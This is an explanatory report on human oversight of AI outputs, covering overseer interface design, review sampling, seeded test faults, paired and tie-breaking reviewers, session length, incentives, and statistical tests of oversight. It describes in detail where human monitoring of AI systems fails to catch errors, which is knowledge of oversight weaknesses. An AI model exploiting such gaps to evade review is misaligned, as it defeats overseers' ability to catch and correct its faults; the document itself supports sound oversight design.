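Recording a view before seeing the AI system's output also requires the person to do the task. This may add only a few seconds for a radiologist who reads every scan anyway, but for someone hired to check a tenth of an AI system's output, doing every case first would remove most of the savings. An organisation could require it only for the most consequential cases and a random sample of the rest.

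### What overseers ask for

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked overseers what they wanted. They held four workshops, each with three psychologists or computer scientists who had marked student work before. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and designed a better interface on paper.

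Most participants began by re-marking every answer, which they found inefficient and often frustrating. The layout encouraged this because it looked like the exams they were used to marking. They wanted to know exactly what their job was, how the AI reached its marks and where it was weak. They also wanted their work to make a difference and to have some contact with other overseers.

All four groups designed ways to sort or group answers so they could focus on borderline fails, unusual answers or very high and low marks. Three groups asked for confidence scores. One participant wanted to start with the AI's least confident marks, "where they need me most". Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, because it would tempt them to go through every answer, and kept only a button for finishing the task. One group separated finding errors from fixing them.

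Some participants asked for features that would make the work less lonely and dull. One group proposed a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with other markers, and another wanted a penguin that danced when a student did well. Several participants wanted to discuss marks with the AI as if it were a colleague. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI could make overseers more biased.

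The team combined these ideas with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve design considerations, such as showing overseers what their corrections have changed. But nobody tested the paper designs, so it is unclear whether they would help people find more errors. Some features could also hide errors. A marker who checks only students just below the pass mark may find some who should have passed, but won't find those who passed because their marks were too generous. One participant who did look for generous marks felt bad about taking points away.

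### A screen for checking CT reports

The table describes a screen for a radiologist who reads every head scan and also oversees the CT tool.

| When | What the radiologist sees | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The scan, any earlier scan and the scanner's model, but not the tool's result | People detected cancers best when they read the mammogram before seeing the computer's marks |
| After recording a view, if the tool suspects a bleed the radiologist didn't report | An alert, with the suspect region beside the same region on the earlier scan | Explanations help most when they make checking easier than redoing the task |
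| With the alert | Marks that the radiologist can switch off | Patterson and Kunar warn that marks on an image can cover the tissue underneath |
| With the alert | How many of the tool's past alerts on this type of scanner were correct, out of how many | Vicente and Matute's participants knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but still followed its mistakes |
| If the tool finds nothing | No message | People missed more cancers when every image had a message |
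| After the case | A button for reporting a fault, and later news of what happened to the patient | The workshop participants wanted to see that their work made a difference |

The tool can flag a suspected bleed on this screen, but it can't mark a scan as clear. If the radiologist reports a bleed and the tool found none, the screen logs the disagreement for the clinical safety officer without interrupting the radiologist. This protects against the tool's misses, but the tool also can't correct a radiologist who mistakenly reports a bleed. The hospital could send the scans with logged disagreements to a second radiologist.

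The hospital would set the alert threshold according to how many alerts its radiologists can properly check in a day, then work out how many bleeds the tool would miss at that threshold. If it would miss too many, the hospital needs a better tool or more time for checking.

Nobody has tested these elements together. Fresh bleeding is an emergency, so the hospital may also want the tool to move suspect scans to the front of the queue. This would be useful, but it would partly defeat the first element, because radiologists would soon realise that the tool had flagged the scans at the front and would no longer be reading them without knowing its result. The hospital should probably accept this, because a long wait could do a bleeding patient more harm than a biased first look.

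## Staffing, review procedures and tests of overseers

That screen is designed for a radiologist who reads every scan. Many organisations can't have people check every output, so they have to decide which outputs people see, how many people judge each one, and how to find out whether the checking works.

### Choosing what people review

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) are faulty. Filtering software flags half of the faulty outputs and 2.3% of the sound ones. What reviewers see depends heavily on how the organisation selects their cases:

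| What people review | Outputs to review | Faulty outputs among them | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| A random sample | 325 | 6 or 7 | 2% |
| Only flagged outputs | 325 | 100 | 31% |
| Only outputs the filter passed | 9,675 | 100 | 1% |

Reviewing every output gives people a chance to catch every fault, but at five minutes per output it takes more than 800 hours. Because faults are rare, reviewers also miss a larger share of them, which is known as the prevalence effect. Reviewing only flagged outputs finds far more faults per hour, but reviewers never see the 100 faulty outputs that the filter passed. Reviewing a random sample finds few faults but gives an unbiased estimate of how common they are, apart from those the reviewers miss.

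An organisation can combine the last two by reviewing all 325 flagged outputs and a random 300 of the rest. If reviewers find three faults among those 300, the best estimate is that the filter passed about 97 faulty outputs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 280. If both groups were shuffled into one queue, about 16% of the outputs in it would be faulty. Reviewers who can't see which outputs the filter flagged also have no reason to skim the others, although they lose a useful cue.

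Two systems with similar accuracy can need different numbers of reviewers. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. Perhaps the second system was better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful.

### An experiment on feedback

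Many labelling companies mix test items with known answers into their workers' ordinary tasks. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied how the choice of test items affects the work. They ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous "blast" cells.

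Two thirds of the images were ordinary work, for which participants received no feedback. Blasts appeared in 20% of these images in every group. The other third were test images, and participants learned the right answer after each one. Depending on the group, 20% or 50% of the test images showed blasts, and participants gave either a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

When 20% of the test images showed blasts, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in their ordinary work and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms with both forms of answer, which brought the two error rates much closer together. But it also raised the share of blasts among all the images from 20% to 30%, so participants may have responded to the feedback, to seeing more blasts, or to both.

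Asking for probabilities did little for individuals, but it helped when the researchers combined nine people's answers. With 20% blasts in the feedback, a majority of yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, while averaging the probabilities missed considerably fewer. The researchers also corrected the probabilities with a formula whose two constants, α and β, they estimated from the test images:

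ln[corrected / (1 − corrected)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the original probability. If α and β were both 1, a probability of 35% would become 59%. Correcting each person's answers separately made individuals miss more blasts, about 60% of them. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person had seen too few test images for a stable correction. Someone who did the minimum of 200 images would have seen only about 13 blasts with feedback. Correcting the group's average as well cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

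Adding more voters is a less reliable remedy. If nine people each miss 35–40% of blasts independently, a majority vote should miss 17–27%, slightly fewer than the 28% in the experiment. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory study in which only 10% of cells were blasts. Students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. Majority votes missed more, and larger groups did worse than smaller ones, because voting amplifies whichever answer most people give.

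Epping and colleagues recommend using separate sets of test items to measure performance and to give feedback. The set that measures performance should have the same base rate as the real work, while the feedback set can contain more positives. This separation would also make sense for an organisation that plants faults in its overseers' work, although the participants were labelling cells rather than checking an AI's answers, and real faults are often much rarer than 20%.

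### Seeded faults

Airports test screeners on a large scale with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback, and the airport can measure their hit rate, the share of these added threats that they detect. At many airports, EU rules require screeners below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport.

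They also asked 51 of the airport's screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the software had placed the object badly or because no attacker would hide it there (for example, a gun on top of a small purse). They judged 65% of the images showing loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those showing a bag.

If screeners recognise fakes, their hit rate overstates how well they find real threats. For example, if they caught all of the unrealistic threats, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. They might also start looking for signs of a fake instead of signs of a weapon. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) mentions an undercover operation in which airport screeners missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives. The gap between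 the two tests is a reason not to rely on seeded faults alone, although it doesn't measure the effect of fakes, because the tests used different methods.

Seeded faults also take up reviewers' time, and they can do harm if nobody removes them. A hospital that plants an error in a CT report needs a reliable way to withdraw it before anyone treats the patient. Anthropic avoided this problem in its planted-command experiment by changing only the text on the screen. Reviewers may also assume that alarming outputs are tests. If 1,000 outputs contain 5 real faults and 20 seeded ones, that assumption will be right for 80% of the faults.

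When the purpose is to measure everyday performance, a few seeded faults are enough, and they don't change the base rate much. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a test at a Boston breast-screening service, where researchers slipped 100 known cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when a group of radiologists read the same cases in a single session. A test session full of faults would therefore have made the service look much better than it was.

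Raising reviewers' detection rate probably requires planting test faults more often and giving reviewers feedback. But the measured rate then applies to reviewers who are used to seeing many faults, and the share of faults they catch may fall if the planting stops.

### Two people checking the same work

Two reviewers can catch more faults than one. If each independently finds 40% of them, together they find 1 − 0.6², or 64%. In Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people searched simulated mammograms for the letter E. Individuals found 40% of the targets, while pairs who couldn't see each other's results found 71%. The pairs also averaged more false alarms, 3.0 in 320 images compared with 1.6 for individuals.

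In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partners. The marks were scripted, and they were correct until the last quarter of the task, when they disappeared. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, but they were not reliably faster than people working alone. Pairs still found 67% of the targets in the last quarter, so sharing marks seems to have done little harm to detection in this task.

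In other tasks, people do less when they share the work, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek cites a study in which people cross-checked an automated chemical plant, either alone or in pairs. Each member of a pair checked so much less than a person working alone that the two together did not reliably check more.

This can also happen when the partner is a machine. In Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students searched circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it had supposedly found. The robot marked every defect until the last quarter of the task, when it missed five. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups searched almost all of each board and said they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with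 the robot looked at the boards less attentively. Therefore, even if a log records that an overseer opened every page, the overseer may not have checked each one properly.

### Using a second person to break ties

Another procedure, the *hybrid confirmation tree*, calls in a second person only when needed. A person and an AI system each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, work out how accurate this is when all errors are independent. With h for each person's accuracy and a for the AI's:

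accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%:

accuracy = 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826

chance of needing a second person = 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.38

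The procedure is therefore right 82.6% of the time and uses 1.38 people per case on average. A majority vote of three people, with the third consulted only to break a tie, would be right 78.4% of the time and use an average of 2.42 people per case.

In effect, the procedure overrules the AI only when two people independently disagree with it. That happens for 49% of its wrong answers (0.7²) and 9% of its right ones (0.3²). If one person's answer always prevailed, that person would overrule 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. Requiring two people therefore catches fewer of the AI's mistakes but also causes far fewer mistaken overrides. In signal detection terms, it raises d′ (the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones) from 1.0 to 1.3 and the criterion (the reluctance to overrule) from 0 to 0.7.

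If people are right 70% of the time, the procedure is more accurate than the AI alone only when the AI is less than about 84% accurate. Above that accuracy, the organisation needs better tie-breakers. *Beyond AI advice* suggests using the most experienced staff as tie-breakers, since they would see only a minority of cases.

### When errors overlap

The calculation overestimates the procedure's accuracy if people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the cases are easy, and people are right on 90% of them and the AI on 95%. On the other half, people are right 50% of the time and the AI 65%. Their overall accuracies are still 70% and 80%, but the procedure is right on 98.1% of easy cases and 57.5% of hard ones. The average is 77.8%, which is worse than using the AI alone.

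When a second person is called in only if the first person and the AI disagree, shared errors cause two problems. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, they agree, so nobody calls the second person. If the AI is right and the first person is wrong, a second person who tends to make the same mistakes as the first is likely to overrule the AI.

Errors do overlap in practice. Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote of three people and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements, but was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets.

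*Beyond AI advice* compares the procedure with showing people the AI's answer and letting them decide. The procedure was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and needed a second person in 22–49% of cases. Most of the gain came from accepting the AI's correct answers. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time, whereas people who saw the AI's advice switched to the right answer only 34% of the time.

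But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. It may therefore suit an organisation that wants fewer mistakes overall better than one that mainly needs people to catch the AI's failures. Both analyses combined answers from people who had worked alone, so they can't show whether people would make less effort if they knew that a colleague might settle the case.

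An organisation that most wants to avoid missing hazards can act whenever either the person or the AI raises a concern. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI that spots 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). If the AI misses every hazard that the researcher misses, the combined miss rate stays at 20%. Acting on either one's concerns also adds the AI's false alarms to the researcher's, and Radpour's calculation doesn't include false alarms.

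### Session length

Rules often limit how long people may watch without a break. According to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), European airport screeners must take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a field study that compared this limit with sessions of up to 60 minutes with optional breaks. The two groups detected the same share of simulated threats.

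One study covered the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The 360 experts who read them set their own pace and took breaks when they chose. Over the first 200 women after a break, the share they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. Average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Two experts read many of the batches in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the order of the cases doesn't explain the change.

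Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no reliable fall in cancer detection and recommend uninterrupted sessions of a length the experts choose. But the study doesn't rule out a modest fall. If the effect builds up steadily, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of detecting a cancer after 200 women runs from 21% lower to 3% higher. In a Norwegian study they cite, correct detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. Readers in both countries seem to have become stricter about what to recall.

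These findings do little to justify having someone watch an agent's log for hours, because the experts could slow down or stop whenever they needed to. The findings do suggest that control over pace and breaks may matter more than a fixed limit for overseers who review finished outputs.

### Targets, authority and responsibility

Giving reviewers plenty of time helps little if targets reward quick approval, as they did in the Robodebt scheme. A target can discourage careful review even if it isn't tied to approvals. For example, if an approval takes one click and a rejection takes ten minutes of paperwork, each rejection makes a daily quota harder to meet.

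In a signal detection model, doubling the penalty for raising a flag increases the best criterion for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 by ln 2 / 1.5, or 0.46. A reviewer who started at a criterion of 0 would then catch 61% of faults instead of 77%, without becoming worse at recognising them. An organisation could reduce the pressure not to flag by excluding time spent on flags from the quota, and by judging reviewers on a random sample of cases that someone else has rechecked.

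Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes how the UK exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Even people with formal authority may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves to be right.

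An organisation should write down who may stop the system, under what conditions, and whose permission they don't need. It should also protect people who stop it for a good reason and turn out to be wrong. Otherwise it is asking them to act on weak evidence while punishing them for false alarms.

Gaube and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning each oversight task, because several people and organisations often share responsibility. For the CT tool, that would include naming a manager on call to suspend it at night. But naming someone does not ensure that they do the task. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. Investigators also criticised the company's system for doing too little to make sure that the driver was watching the road.

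### Testing an oversight arrangement

An organisation can test whether its arrangement works by giving overseers cases with known answers and counting hits and false alarms. Suppose the hospital slips 50 faulty and 200 sound CT reports into its radiologists' normal work over several months. The radiologists reject 40 of the faulty reports (80%) and 10 of the sound ones (5%), which gives a d′ of about 2.5 and a criterion of 0.4.

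With so few cases, both rates are uncertain. For a share s of n cases, a common formula for the 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) is:

[s + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n)

This gives intervals of 67–89% for the hit rate and 2.7–9.0% for the false-alarm rate. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. The formula assumes the cases are independent. If three radiologists read all of them, the results are weaker evidence about the department's other radiologists than these intervals suggest.

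The instructions given to reviewers also affect whether they catch errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a calibration protocol for AI judgement in science, describes human oversight as an experimental procedure. The procedure starts with an independently established answer, introduces one known error, and compares neutral conditions with ones that explicitly call for an audit. A hospital could make a similar comparison with its radiologists. If they caught 80% of planted errors when asked to look for them but 30% otherwise, they could recognise most of the errors but usually weren't looking, so more training in what errors look like would do little good.

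How long the whole arrangement takes to detect a fault also matters. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes measures for companies that use AI in their own research, recommends reporting the share of outputs with defects and the time until discovery for each level of severity. The figures should include faults that nobody has found. Suppose a company plants 20 faults, and its staff find 12 within a day and 3 more within a week, but the other 5 remain undiscovered after a month. The average detection time for the 15 discovered faults would look excellent, but it would leave out a quarter of the faults.

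Planting a fault can also test what happens after detection. The hospital could simulate a sudden rise in missed bleeds and record when the safety officer notices, when the warning reaches someone with the authority to suspend the tool, and when the tool stops.

Finally, the organisation should compare the results with human review to those of the system alone. If 2% of 10,000 real reports are faulty, the CT tool alone makes 200 mistakes. At the hit and false-alarm rates from the test, the radiologists would correct 160 of these but wrongly reject 490 sound reports, leaving 530 mistakes. Their review reduces total harm only if a missed fault is more than about three times as harmful as a wrongly rejected report. This threshold ranges from 1.5 times at the favourable ends of both confidence intervals to 6.6 times at the unfavourable ends.

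For low-risk decisions, an organisation could let a random share of outputs through without review and compare outcomes for the people affected with outcomes for those whose outputs were reviewed. A hospital can't reasonably do that with suspected bleeds, but it can store the tool's original report beside the radiologist's final one and compare both with the diagnosis that later scans or treatment confirm. Patients who never have another scan will be missing from that comparison, so a specialist should also reread a random sample of their scans.
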